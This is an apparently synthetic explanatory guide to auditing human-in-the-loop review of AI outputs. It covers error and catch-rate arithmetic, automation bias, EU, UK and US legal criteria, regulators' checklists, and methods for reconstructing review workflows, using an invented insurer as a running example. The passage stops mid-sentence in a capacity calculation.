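# Auditing Human Review of AI Outputs: Workflow, Incident History, Reviewer Competence and Power to Override

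## What human review of AI output is and what an audit of it asks

Human review of AI output, commonly called human-in-the-loop (HITL) review, is the practice of requiring a person to accept, change or reject an AI system's output before it takes effect. That person is the reviewer, and a decision to change or reject the output is an override. Insurers, employers, benefits offices and hospitals rely on human review for decisions about people. AI companies rely on it when staff rate a model's answers, read conversations that a filter has flagged, or approve the actions of a coding agent (a program that writes and runs software for its user).

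Organisations add human review because AI systems make mistakes and, in some fields, because the law requires it. The review can fail because reviewers miss errors, or because they spot them but their objections change nothing. In an audit of human review, someone independent of the people who run it examines how often reviewers catch wrong outputs and whether their overrides stand.

### Review, monitoring and later checks

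People use "human in the loop" loosely, for anyone from a data labeller to a manager who could in theory reverse a hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a stricter test based on whether the process can produce a decision without the person. When a reviewer is in the loop, nothing goes out until that reviewer acts. A "human on the loop" monitors a running system and can stop or redirect it, but the process otherwise continues without them.

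An auditor tests a review step by asking what happens to a case when the reviewer does nothing. The step is a gate if the case waits for the reviewer's decision. If the software releases the case after 48 hours, the reviewer can only veto it, whatever the company calls the step, and any case the reviewer doesn't reach in time on a busy day is released without a human decision.

Someone who checks a sample of last month's decisions can have the model retrained or its settings changed, but can no longer stop those decisions because they have already taken effect. A delay does not always have this result. Baum and Laux point out that when an organisation holds a whole batch back until someone has checked it, the checker can still stop each decision in it.

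They also warn that a reviewer who must click "approve" on every case, and does so out of routine, is in the loop but oversees nothing. Much of an audit consists of distinguishing that reviewer from one who exercises judgement, since both leave the same approvals in the log.

### Three examples

A hypothetical insurer uses an AI system to read each claim and recommend approving or denying it. The system makes 24,000 recommendations a month, and 4% of them are wrong. One of twenty reviewers must confirm or override each recommendation before the insurer pays or sends a refusal, which makes this a simple example of human-in-the-loop (HITL) review. Each reviewer handles 1,200 cases a month, or 60 a day over 20 working days. In a seven-hour day, that allows seven minutes per case.

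Rating work at an AI company is harder to classify. A rater scores a chatbot's answers, and the company trains later versions on the scores. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, count feedback and data labelling as human-in-the-loop work. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study in which tutors gave feedback on an AI's answers in students' chat logs, classes that task as after-the-fact review on the loop. Both classifications can be right because an answer can have more than one effect. The rating comes too late for a student who has already read the answer, but if the company admits no answer to its training data without a rating, the rating comes before the answer can affect training. An auditor therefore has to write down which effect the review is meant to control.

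According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, its coding agent Claude Code by default asked users for approval before running commands or modifying files, and over time users stopped paying close attention to what they were approving, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. It made auto mode, which automates the checking, the default on several plans, and reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure Anthropic tested. The 97% approval rate alone would not show this, because most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands that a careful user would also approve.

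### The four results of a review

An AI output is either correct or wrong when it reaches the reviewer, and the reviewer either accepts it or overrides it. That gives four results. Three rates fix how often each occurs:

- The AI error rate, *e*, is the share of AI outputs that are wrong when they reach the reviewer.
- The catch rate, *h*, is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override.
- The false override rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that reviewers override.

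The table shows each result as a share of all outputs. The counts are for one month at the invented insurer, assuming its reviewers catch half of the wrong recommendations (*h* = 50%) and override 2% of the correct ones (*f* = 2%).

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| AI output correct | Correct acceptance: (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*); 22,579 cases | Wrong override: (1 − *e*)*f*; 461 cases |
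| AI output wrong | Wrong acceptance: *e*(1 − *h*); 480 cases | Correct override: *eh*; 480 cases |

The override rate, the share of all reviewed outputs that reviewers override, is *eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*. Here it is 3.9%, almost the same as the AI's 4% error rate. Half of the errors are still getting through, but a manager might take the match as a sign that reviewers are removing them.

Review barely reduces the total number of wrong decisions either. Without review the insurer would make 960 a month. With it, the insurer makes 941, of which reviewers missed 480 and introduced 461. Review lowers the total only if *eh* > (1 − *e*)*f*, or equivalently if *h*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*. At an error rate of 4% that threshold is 24, so a reviewer who catches half of the errors can wrongly override at most about 2.1% of correct recommendations before review adds more errors than it removes.

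This arithmetic gives every mistake the same weight. Wrongly refusing a valid claim and wrongly paying an invalid one hurt different people, and an auditor would normally count them separately. The arithmetic also assumes that the reviewer chooses between two answers. If the reviewer can rewrite an output, an override may replace one error with another, and those cases need a separate count.

The scheme comes from signal detection theory, the study of how well an observer tells a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied the theory to human oversight. Authors define its terms differently, and the differences can reverse a finding. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act as overseers, the "hit rate" is the share of errors that the overseer rejects (*h*). In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), it is the probability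 that a person accepts correct AI advice, calculated only over cases where the person at first disagreed with the AI. A 90% hit rate could therefore describe a vigilant reviewer or a compliant one, so an audit report that uses the term without defining it is close to useless.

### Automation bias and reference answers

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and neglect evidence against it. It lowers the rate *h* given above. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, note that it is especially likely when a system performs well, because it is then reasonable to turn one's attention to other work. A reviewer at the invented insurer meets two or three wrong recommendations among the day's 60, and learns to look less closely after weeks of agreeing with the system without mishap. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised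 distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, describes the opposite tendency, "algorithm aversion", which is a preference for human judgement even over a more accurate algorithm. It would raise *f*. Experiments have measured both tendencies, and the results vary with the task and the people.

To calculate *h* or *f*, an auditor must first decide which outputs were wrong. A reference answer is the answer the auditor treats as correct when scoring a decision, along with a record of who set it and how. At the insurer, two senior examiners might set it by applying the policy terms to the full claim file, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the reviewer's decision. The reviewers' own decisions cannot be used as reference answers, because treating every override and every acceptance as correct would make the catch rate 100% regardless of how many errors the reviewers missed.

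Reference answers are weakest for open-ended outputs. Mitchell and colleagues observe that long text and code often have no single correct answer to check against. An auditor of rating work may have to rely on the judgement of several experts instead and report how far they agreed. *Beyond Accuracy*, for example, reports the level of agreement between two people who independently labelled a sample of 103 overseers' reasons without knowing which model or test condition had produced them.

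### The control on paper and the control in use

In auditing, a control is a step that prevents or detects errors. A 2026 article on the legal commentary site Mondaq distinguishes three things that organisations tend to confuse when they use the word. The stated control is the sentence in the policy, such as a promise that a person will review AI output. The operating control is the mechanism that fulfils the promise, in this case a trained reviewer with access to the underlying file, time to read it and authority to refuse. The evidence of operation is the record that this happened in particular cases. An approval log may prove that someone clicked without showing what that person had looked at.

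Financial auditors test a control for design effectiveness and operating effectiveness, as defined in *AS 2201*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for audits of controls over financial reporting. Design effectiveness is whether the control would work if people with the necessary authority and competence carried it out as written. Operating effectiveness is whether the control, as people actually performed it, worked during the period under audit.

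The distinction determines what needs fixing. Suppose the insurer's screen shows reviewers the AI's summary of a claim but no link to the file. Even a perfect reviewer would miss errors that can't be detected from the summary alone, so the design is at fault and more training would not help. If the screen includes the link but reviewers rarely open it, the design may be sound while the operation fails.

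*AS 2201* also ranks the kinds of test by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily give. Inquiry is the weakest, and is never sufficient alone; observation, inspection of documents and re-performance of the control follow in rising order. Each has a counterpart in human review:

- **Inquiry and observation:** the auditor interviews reviewers and sits beside them as they work.
- **Inspection:** the auditor reads decision logs and reports of near misses (errors that someone caught, by design or by luck, before they did harm). Training records go into a competency matrix, a table that sets the knowledge and skills each reviewer role requires against the evidence that each person has them.
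- **Re-performance:** in a blind re-review, a second person decides a past case without seeing the AI output or the first decision. Auditors can also use planted errors, known wrong outputs that they put into the queue to see whether reviewers catch them.

Auditors plant errors because a random sample of 100 claims at the insurer would contain only about four wrong recommendations, far too few to estimate the share that reviewers catch.

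### Four conditions for effective oversight

A low catch rate indicates a problem but not its cause. To look for the cause, an auditor can use four conditions from Sterz and colleagues, who argue that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk and that a person can do this only by meeting all four. The right-hand column lists the audit work relevant to each condition.

| Condition | For a claims reviewer | Audit work that tests it |
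|---|---|---|
| Causal power: the person can affect the outcome | An override changes the payment or the letter | Trial overrides, which the auditor follows through to the final record |
| Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation | The reviewer sees the claim file and understands the policy terms | Reconstruction of the workflow; checks on qualifications; planted errors |
| Self-control: the person can choose an action and carry it out | The reviewer can stay attentive through a day of 60 cases | Decision times and workload records; planted errors late in a shift |
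| Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk | The reviewer aims to decide claims correctly, even when the queue is long | Targets and bonus rules; interviews; the history of past overrides |

Causal power excludes what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Managers can also prevent reviewers from using authority they formally have. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes how Polish job advisers between 2014 and 2019 could formally change an algorithm's classification of job seekers, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them to. It also treats Australia's Robodebt scheme as a failure of intentions, because staff had the power to stop wrongful debt notices but their targets rewarded volume.

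Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list because they regard it as something that makes the conditions easier to meet, whereas *AS 2201* lists it alongside authority. In practice an auditor checks it either way, since a reviewer who cannot read a medical invoice has little epistemic access to a disputed one. It is harder to decide how much of each condition is enough, because all four are matters of degree and Sterz and colleagues leave the threshold open. The auditor has to set that threshold for the case at hand and defend it.

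A broader definition came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) summarises the discussions, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents the resulting framework. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system in a specific task and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it, to reduce risk sufficiently. Oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. "Deliberate" means that the organisation has assigned the role to named people and trained them for it.

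The framework also covers more than the individual reviewer. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. A claims reviewer who notices the same error every Monday can override it each time, but someone responsible for systemic oversight has to get the model fixed. The researchers also provide a documentation template for auditors, among others. When they applied it to a hiring process, they found two designated overseers and a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

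### Who audits, and what independence requires

An organisation's internal audit department, an outside firm or a regulator can audit human review of AI output. Internal auditors know the systems and can repeat the audit every quarter, but they work for the organisation they examine. An outside firm is more independent, though the organisation usually pays its fee. Regulators may have legal powers to demand records, but they seldom have time to sit with reviewers for a week.

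The PCAOB standard AS 1000 includes independence, competence and professional skepticism among the general principles of the audit profession (Federal Register, 2024). According to Laux, independence erodes when auditors who hope for repeat commissions come to share their clients' interests. Rotating auditors is one remedy, but it removes people who have learned how a system works, so Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence.

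In an audit of human review, the test must also be set up independently. The auditor, rather than the review manager, should draw the sample of cases. People outside the review team should set the reference answers, and nobody who supervises the reviewers should know where the planted errors are. At the invented insurer, an internal audit team that reported to the head of claims would struggle to meet these requirements, because the head of claims is also responsible for how fast the 20 reviewers clear the queue.

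## The laws, standards and checklists an auditor measures against

An audit finding compares what an organisation does with what it should do, so the auditor needs a written criterion for each test. Criteria can come from laws, regulators' guidance, technical standards, checklists and the organisation's own policy, but these differ in how binding they are. An auditor can report a legal breach only if the rule already binds the organisation. Laws not yet in force and draft guidance can still serve as benchmarks if the audit report identifies them as such.

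### The EU AI Act and its unfinished standards

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" system (the company that supplies it) to design it so that overseers can understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and public administration. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints Article 14 in full.

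Some of these abilities are easy to test. A trial override shows whether a reviewer can reverse an output, and a drill shows whether the stop procedure works. An auditor can test knowledge of the system's limitations by checking whether reviewers recognise the error types listed in the provider's documentation when they appear in real cases. Awareness of automation bias is harder to test, because a reviewer can describe the bias accurately and still follow the next wrong recommendation.

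Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, requiring two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work. An auditor would look for two records that the checkers made independently.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Training certificates are evidence of only part of this, so the auditor also needs evidence that reviewers can do the work and that managers let their overrides stand.

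The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles without changing them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A system already in service on the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private employer could therefore keep an old hiring tool for years without Article 14 applying to it.

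The same regulation weakened Article 4, on AI literacy, which already applies. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A training programme may therefore satisfy Article 4 even if some reviewers learned little from it.

The invented insurer might fall outside the high-risk rules, because Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but does not name claims handling. An auditor would need a legal opinion on the system's classification before treating Article 14 as binding.

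Delays in writing technical standards were one reason for the postponement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing a trustworthiness framework for AI that includes prEN 18229-3 ("prEN" marks a draft). ISO/IEC 42105, which gives international guidance on human oversight, was at the committee-draft stage when Langer and colleagues wrote in 2025. An auditor should check the current stage of both documents before citing them, and should not present guidance as mandatory.

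### Data protection law in the EU and the UK

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), limits in Article 22 when an organisation may leave a decision "solely" to software if the outcome affects a person's legal position or matters to them about as much. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces how regulators have read that word. In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities required human involvement to be meaningful, "not a token review", so a decision still falls under Article 22 if the reviewer approves every score the software produces.

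An organisation that says Article 22 does not apply because its staff review each case is making a factual claim about how those staff work. Approval logs alone cannot prove that claim, so the auditor needs evidence from particular cases that reviewers read the file and sometimes changed the result.

The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank that receives it "draws strongly" on it. An auditor of a bank that buys in scores should examine how much weight its reviewers give them, because having a person make the final decision does not by itself take the score outside the rule.

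Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. This review happens on request after an automated decision, whereas human-in-the-loop review happens before every decision takes effect. An organisation may run both, and good results in one are not evidence that the other works.

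The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed. The authority found that the decisions were fully automated, so the case does not show how weak a human review must be before it counts as no review. For that question, an auditor in the Netherlands can consult the authority's July 2025 guidance on meaningful human intervention.

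The UK relaxed its version of the rule on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22. Rijo explains that organisations may now take significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, but restrictions remain where the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health records. A British health insurer would therefore have more reason than most organisations to show that its reviewers are meaningfully involved.

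The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), interprets the new articles in draft guidance dated 31 March 2026, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. The accompanying chapter, *What is ADM?*, sets out a three-part test: whether the system makes a decision about a person, whether that decision is significant, and whether it lacks meaningful human involvement.

The guidance is not final. The consultation closed on 29 May, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final text would follow in the summer. But the ICO's *Technology* page, which lists guidance in development, gives winter 2026, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still referred to the guidance as forthcoming on 13 November. A statutory code of practice should follow in 2027. It will carry more weight than ordinary guidance because courts will have to take it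 into account where it is relevant.

### Rules in the United States

Arizona's HB 2175, a 2025 state law, is more specific about who must review a case. Before a health insurer denies care as not medically necessary, a medical director must review the denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. If the invented insurer sold health cover in Arizona, approval by one of its twenty claims reviewers would not be enough for such a denial. The auditor would look for the medical director's own reasons in each file and would treat a batch of denials signed within a minute as evidence of a breach.

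Reuters reported in December that the White House commitments of September 2026 call for six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The terms reported so far contain no requirement on human review that an auditor could test.

### The ICO's audit toolkit

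The ICO's *Human review*, a page in its AI audit toolkit, is more practical than statutes, which rarely describe how a working review looks from day to day. It sets out two control measures. The first is that reviewers have the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge the AI's decisions. The second is that reviewers' mistakes do not corrupt the system's future decisions, as could happen if a company retrained its model on faulty overrides. The table lists all the expectations under both measures, with examples of evidence from the invented insurer.

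| ICO expectation | Evidence at the insurer |
|---|---|
| **Meaningful review** | |
| Assess regularly where human review is most useful | Dated assessments that explain which claims need a reviewer |
| Document how reviewers test the system for accuracy and bias | A written method, with error rates for different groups of claimants |
| Document the test criteria, sampling, accuracy targets and tolerances | A plan that sets a maximum AI error rate and compares it with the measured 4% |
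| Log overrides and the reasons for them | About 940 entries a month, with reasons specific to each claim |
| Report test results to senior management | Minutes that record what managers decided |
| Check review work done by contractors | The insurer's own checks on any outsourced cases |
| Ensure that reviewers have appropriate qualifications | Each reviewer's certificates, set against the job requirements |
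| Set a manageable caseload | Cases per reviewer, set against the time a careful review takes |
| Provide adequate training | Course materials and later test results |
| Make reviewers independent and able to influence senior decisions | Reporting lines, and an objection that led to a change |
| **Protection against reviewers' errors** | |
| Keep the provider's and deployer's reviews separate | Separate procedures and records for the software vendor and the insurer |
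| Log review decisions and the considerations behind them | Reasons for a sample of decisions |
| Ensure that the process is well designed, for example by testing a sample | The results of a trial on past claims |
| Allow re-review and reversal | Reopened cases after the insurer found an unreliable reviewer |

The ICO adds options that an organisation may consider, most of them operational, such as standard review procedures, a fallback for when reviewers doubt the system's competence, and a return to manual processing when accuracy drops below the agreed level. It also suggests tools that detect reviewers' errors and a "mystery shopping" exercise to check that reviewers' input is meaningful.

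None of the toolkit's expectations sets a target for the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, which is the number an auditor most needs. Its accuracy targets apply to the AI system's outputs, and mystery shopping, which tests the reviewers themselves, is optional. An organisation could therefore meet many of the page's expectations by keeping good records of a review that catches very few errors. The page still cites the old Article 22, so a UK auditor should check any legal finding against Articles 22A to 22D.

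### The EDPS checklist

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, covers more of the reviewer's working conditions. The EDPS supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions and wrote the checklist for their self-assessment. Other organisations can use its items, but it does not bind them. The EDPS warns that it did not design the checklist as a formal compliance test, so an organisation cannot use a completed copy to show that it has met the GDPR or the AI Act.

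The upper part of the table applies to any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect people, and the lower part applies where staff supervise a system and have the authority to intervene.

| Heading | What the organisation should have |
|---|---|
| **All systems that affect people** | |
| Governance | Documented roles, responsibilities and escalation procedures |
| User training | Mandatory training on the system's limits; practice on known failures; material on ethics and automation bias |
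| Accountability | Root-cause analysis after failures; a fresh look at oversight after each system update; decision logs; lessons that feed into training |
| Engagement | Measures such as error detection rate and override frequency; regular reports to managers; training for top management |
| Explainability | Plain-language reasons; decisions traceable to their grounds; confidence scores |
| Four-eyes principle | More than one independent reviewer for high-stakes decisions; a way to settle disagreements; records of how often operators agree with each other |
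| Feedback loops | Accessible appeals; feedback that informs retraining or updates |
| Expertise | A current competency matrix for each role |
| Critical awareness | Periodic tests without the system's help; rotation between tasks |
| **Systems with supervising operators** | |
| Authorisation | Defined tasks; an explicit power to override; authority to halt the whole system without reprisal |
| Time for review | A maximum workload per shift; no competing tasks; breaks after high-stakes or distressing decisions |
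| Interface design | Usability and accessibility tests; measured reaction times; easy override controls; masking of unnecessary sensitive data |
| Auditing | Analysis of all overrides; an independent outside audit; periodic internal audits of decision logs |
| Vigilance aids | Regular simulated anomalies, with measured accuracy and speed of response |
| Sampling | A defined sample rate and a mix of outcomes |

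An auditor can confirm the governance and authorisation items largely from documents, although only a trial shows whether a reviewer can halt the system without reprisal. The organisation should have figures for the items on engagement, critical awareness and vigilance. If it ticks "vigilance aids" but has no response rates, it has either not run the exercises or not kept the results, and the auditor should not accept the tick.

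Someone could easily satisfy the sampling item without learning much. The EDPS gives 10% as an example sample rate, which at the invented insurer means 2,400 logs a month. Those logs contain about 96 wrong recommendations, and reviewers will have caught 48 of them. An auditor who only checks that the logs are complete will miss the other 48, because finding them requires someone to decide the claims again.

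Even when the result is good, the EDPS considers a system's design deficient if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly, and says the organisation should not put it into production until it has dealt with the risks. The checklist sets no figure for "frequent", so the auditor should look at the harm that each error could do as well as the number of overrides.

### Checklists against empirical tests

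Langer and colleagues describe a choice between two ways of testing compliance with Article 14. One is a checklist, with items such as whether the organisation has told overseers about automation bias or whether a stop button exists. Auditors can apply it quickly with methods they already use. But a checklist can keep getting longer and more specific without ever covering what makes oversight effective, and an organisation can pass it with a process that doesn't reduce the risk.

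In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers measure whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare designs, for example by showing different explanations to different groups. These tests give direct evidence of effectiveness, but they require time and people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction. A result from hiring may not hold for medical diagnosis, and a local result may become outdated when the model or staff change. Broader conclusions often require several studies.

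Langer and colleagues suggest starting with the checklist and adding an empirical test if the results are not clear enough. This saves money, but it could miss the most worrying case. At the invented insurer, every reviewer might have a training certificate, a working override button and a written procedure. The checklist result would be clear, so nobody would order a test, and reviewers would go on missing half of the errors. An auditor can prevent this by requiring a test wherever a wrong decision could do serious harm, regardless of the checklist result.

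The cost objection is also weaker for an audit than for research. A study of which kind of explanation helps overseers in general needs many participants and several settings. The insurer's auditor only needs to know whether 20 reviewers catch errors in one queue. The auditor can find out by running a test in that queue, but must repeat it when the model, the staff or the work changes substantially.

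Some requirements, such as fairness, remain difficult under either method. No system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so the auditor must say which one applies before counting unfair outputs as errors.

### How to make a vague requirement measurable

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives indicators an auditor can use to measure qualities such as "competence". The paper concerns AI in software security and reports no new experiment, so its indicators are reasoned proposals. Most of them transfer easily to other review work. The table pairs Ghanem's seven conditions with their indicators and adds an example of failure at the insurer.

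| Condition | Indicator | Failure at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Catch rate on planted errors when reviewers work unaided | Reviewers cannot decide claims correctly without the recommendation |
| Time | Median review time against the time available; length of the queue | A careful review takes longer than seven minutes |
| Information | Missing fields in decision records | Records contain the AI's summary but no link to the claim file |
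| Judgement before verdict | Share of decisions with a judgement recorded before the AI's answer appears; disagreement rate | The screen shows the recommendation first |
| Vigilance | Catch rate on planted errors over time; override rate against the AI error rate | The catch rate falls as reviewers get used to the system |
| Organisational independence | Reporting lines; a register of conflicts of interest | Reviewers report to the manager who runs the AI system |
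| Halt authority | Time taken to stop the system in exercises; a log of drills | Nobody has ever tried the stop procedure |

An auditor can put a number on the ICO's "manageable caseload" by asking senior examiners to decide a sample of claims carefully and recording how long they take. If the average is ten minutes, a reviewer can decide 42 cases in a seven-hour day. The insurer would fail that test by a wide margin, because it expects 60 cases a day from each reviewer, which would take ten hours. To clear 24,000 claims a month at the careful pace, it would need 29 reviewers instead of 20.

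An auditor can measure awareness of automation bias in a similar way. Reviewers decide some claims without seeing the AI's recommendation and comparable claims after seeing it. Suppose that when the AI is wrong, they decide correctly 80% of the time without its recommendation but only 50% of the time with it. The 30-point gap estimates how much the recommendation reduces their accuracy in those cases. It is much better evidence than a signed statement that they know about the bias.

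An indicator can also mislead an auditor who uses it alone. Ghanem compares the override rate with the AI error rate because a reviewer who never overrides a system known to make errors is not really reviewing. The insurer would pass this comparison while missing half of the errors, so the auditor also needs the catch rate on planted errors, which Ghanem lists too.

Ghanem's table contains no pass thresholds, so the auditor has to choose them. Langer and colleagues warn that an organisation can defend almost any oversight arrangement in hindsight as the best possible. The auditor should therefore record each threshold and the reason for it before seeing the results.

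## Reconstructing the review workflow as it runs

Once the criteria are fixed, the auditor has to find out what process they apply to. A written procedure describes what managers intended when they approved it, and the staff, software and workload may have changed since. The auditor therefore reconstructs the workflow from documents, individual cases, observation and system logs, and looks for places where these sources conflict.

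### The document request

The work starts before anyone visits. The ICO's guide to its AI audits explains that its auditors ask in advance for policies, technical specifications, operating procedures and training modules, and may also ask for the performance figures that managers use. At the invented insurer, the request would cover:

- every version of the review procedure in force during the audit period
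- the AI system's settings, including any amount below which it pays automatically and what it does with claims that nobody opens
- a list of changes to the model, the settings and the reviewers' screen
- staff rosters, and contracts with any outside reviewers
- the reports on the queue that managers receive each week
- a month of raw logs from the AI system, the review software and the payment system, with an explanation of each field

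The logs should be raw because whoever prepares a summary also decides what counts as a review. The auditor draws a first map of the workflow from the documents and marks each contradiction to investigate, such as a procedure that requires a person to check every claim when the settings release small payments automatically.

### Following single cases

Financial auditors test such a map with a walkthrough. The PCAOB's *AS 2110*, a standard on identifying audit risks, describes the auditor following one transaction from its origin to the financial records, using the same documents and computer systems as the staff. In an audit of human review, the walkthrough starts with an AI output and ends with its effect on someone, such as a payment or a refusal letter.

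Suppose the insurer's system recommends refusing a water-damage claim at 9:02. A reviewer opens the claim at 11:40, sees the recommendation and a summary, and confirms the refusal at 11:43 without opening the file. The software sends the letter in a batch at 18:00. The auditor learns from this one claim that the recommendation appears before the evidence, that reviewers can decide without opening the file, and that the insurer has about six hours to correct a mistake before the letter goes out.

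At each important step, the auditor asks staff what they think the procedure requires. *AS 2110* also recommends questions that go beyond the single case. Asking "What happens if nobody opens this claim by Friday?" may reveal an automatic release that the procedure omits. Asking "What did you do the last time a document was missing?" is better than asking what the rule is, because the answer describes a real event.

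A single walkthrough covers only one route, so the auditor should follow at least one case where a reviewer accepted the AI's output, one where a reviewer overrode it, one that went to a supervisor, one that a contractor handled and one that arrived outside office hours. The auditor should also trace some cases backwards, from a refusal letter to the reviewer's decision, because an auditor who starts from the review queue will never find a claim that bypassed it. Under *AS 2110*, walkthroughs are ordinarily enough to evaluate a control's design and to confirm that the company is using it. Later tests check whether the control worked all year.

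### Sitting beside reviewers

Observation reveals habits that staff may not think to mention. The auditor watches an hour or more of ordinary work and notes which screens the reviewer opens, in what order, and whom the reviewer asks for help. The ICO's auditors often do this remotely by screen share. In ICO audits, the organisation schedules interviews in consultation with the audit team. For observation, the auditor should choose at least some of the people and times, because managers may otherwise pick their best reviewers and a quiet time.

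The auditor should also check whether reviewers use AI tools of their own. In a survey of 2,590 developers reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 82% had used AI to review code, and 80% of those used it at least half the time. A claims reviewer who pastes the file into a chatbot and copies its answer leaves the same log entry as one who read the file. Reviewers are more likely to show the auditor that they do this if managers have agreed in writing not to punish them for what the auditor sees.

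### What to record

*When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) proposes a standard workflow record that covers the AI system's tasks and authority, the points where people review, override or escalate, the handling of exceptions, and the total effort, including checking and repair. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of AI agents, specifies a record of who made each human decision and with what authority, what information that person saw, the time, and any changes. It also treats a reviewer's absence as a failure that the organisation must plan for with, for example, a substitute or a safe fallback.

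The table applies these ideas to the insurer.

| What to record | Question to answer | Where to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Who decided the claim, and did that person have authority over this type of claim? | Login records, compared with the roster |
| Information and its order | Does the recommendation appear before the claim file? | Observation; dated screenshots |
| Model version | Which version and settings produced the recommendation? | AI system log; release records |
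| Default action | What happens if nobody acts? | Settings; a test claim left untouched |
| Disagreement | Who receives a disputed claim, and who has the last word? | Escalated claims, followed to the end |
| Outputs that skip review | Which rules release a claim without a person? | Settings; comparison of logs |
| Contractors | What do outside reviewers see, and who checks their work? | Contract; a walkthrough at the contractor's office |

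Contractors need their own walkthrough because their screens and instructions may differ from those of the insurer's staff. If the contract gives the insurer no right to inspect the contractor's logs, the auditor should report the contractor's part of the workflow as unverified.

### Matching outputs to reviews

To find outputs that skipped review, the auditor compares the AI system's log with the review log, claim by claim. Comparing totals is not enough, because they can match even when people did not review every claim. Suppose both logs at the insurer have 24,000 entries for the month, but 500 review entries are second decisions on reopened claims and 300 come from an automated account that clears expired claims. People therefore decided only 23,200 claims, and the other 800 took effect without a human decision.

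He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, made this kind of comparison at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed with AI. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

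The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved silently stayed at about half. Late in the period, the company began to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval. The company measured success by the number of completed pull requests, which did not reveal any of these changes in review. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, so He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they caution that this measure misses many defects.

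Bots had produced about 38% of the review entries in the logs. The researchers identified the bots from account names and behaviour, and checked doubtful cases by hand. An auditor who counted every entry as a human review would have greatly overstated human coverage. The tool-usage logs did not record which AI model a developer had used, so nobody could tell from them when each developer switched to a new model.

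### The capacity check

Even if all 24,000 claims reach a reviewer, the reviewers may not have time to examine them. The earlier figure of seven minutes a claim holds only if reviewers spend the whole seven-hour day on claims. If calendars and observation show that meetings, training and phone calls take an hour a day, each reviewer has 120 hours a month for review. The twenty reviewers together then have 2,400 hours, or six minutes a claim.

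If a competent review takes ten minutes, as in the earlier staffing estimate, the share of claims that the team can properly review is:

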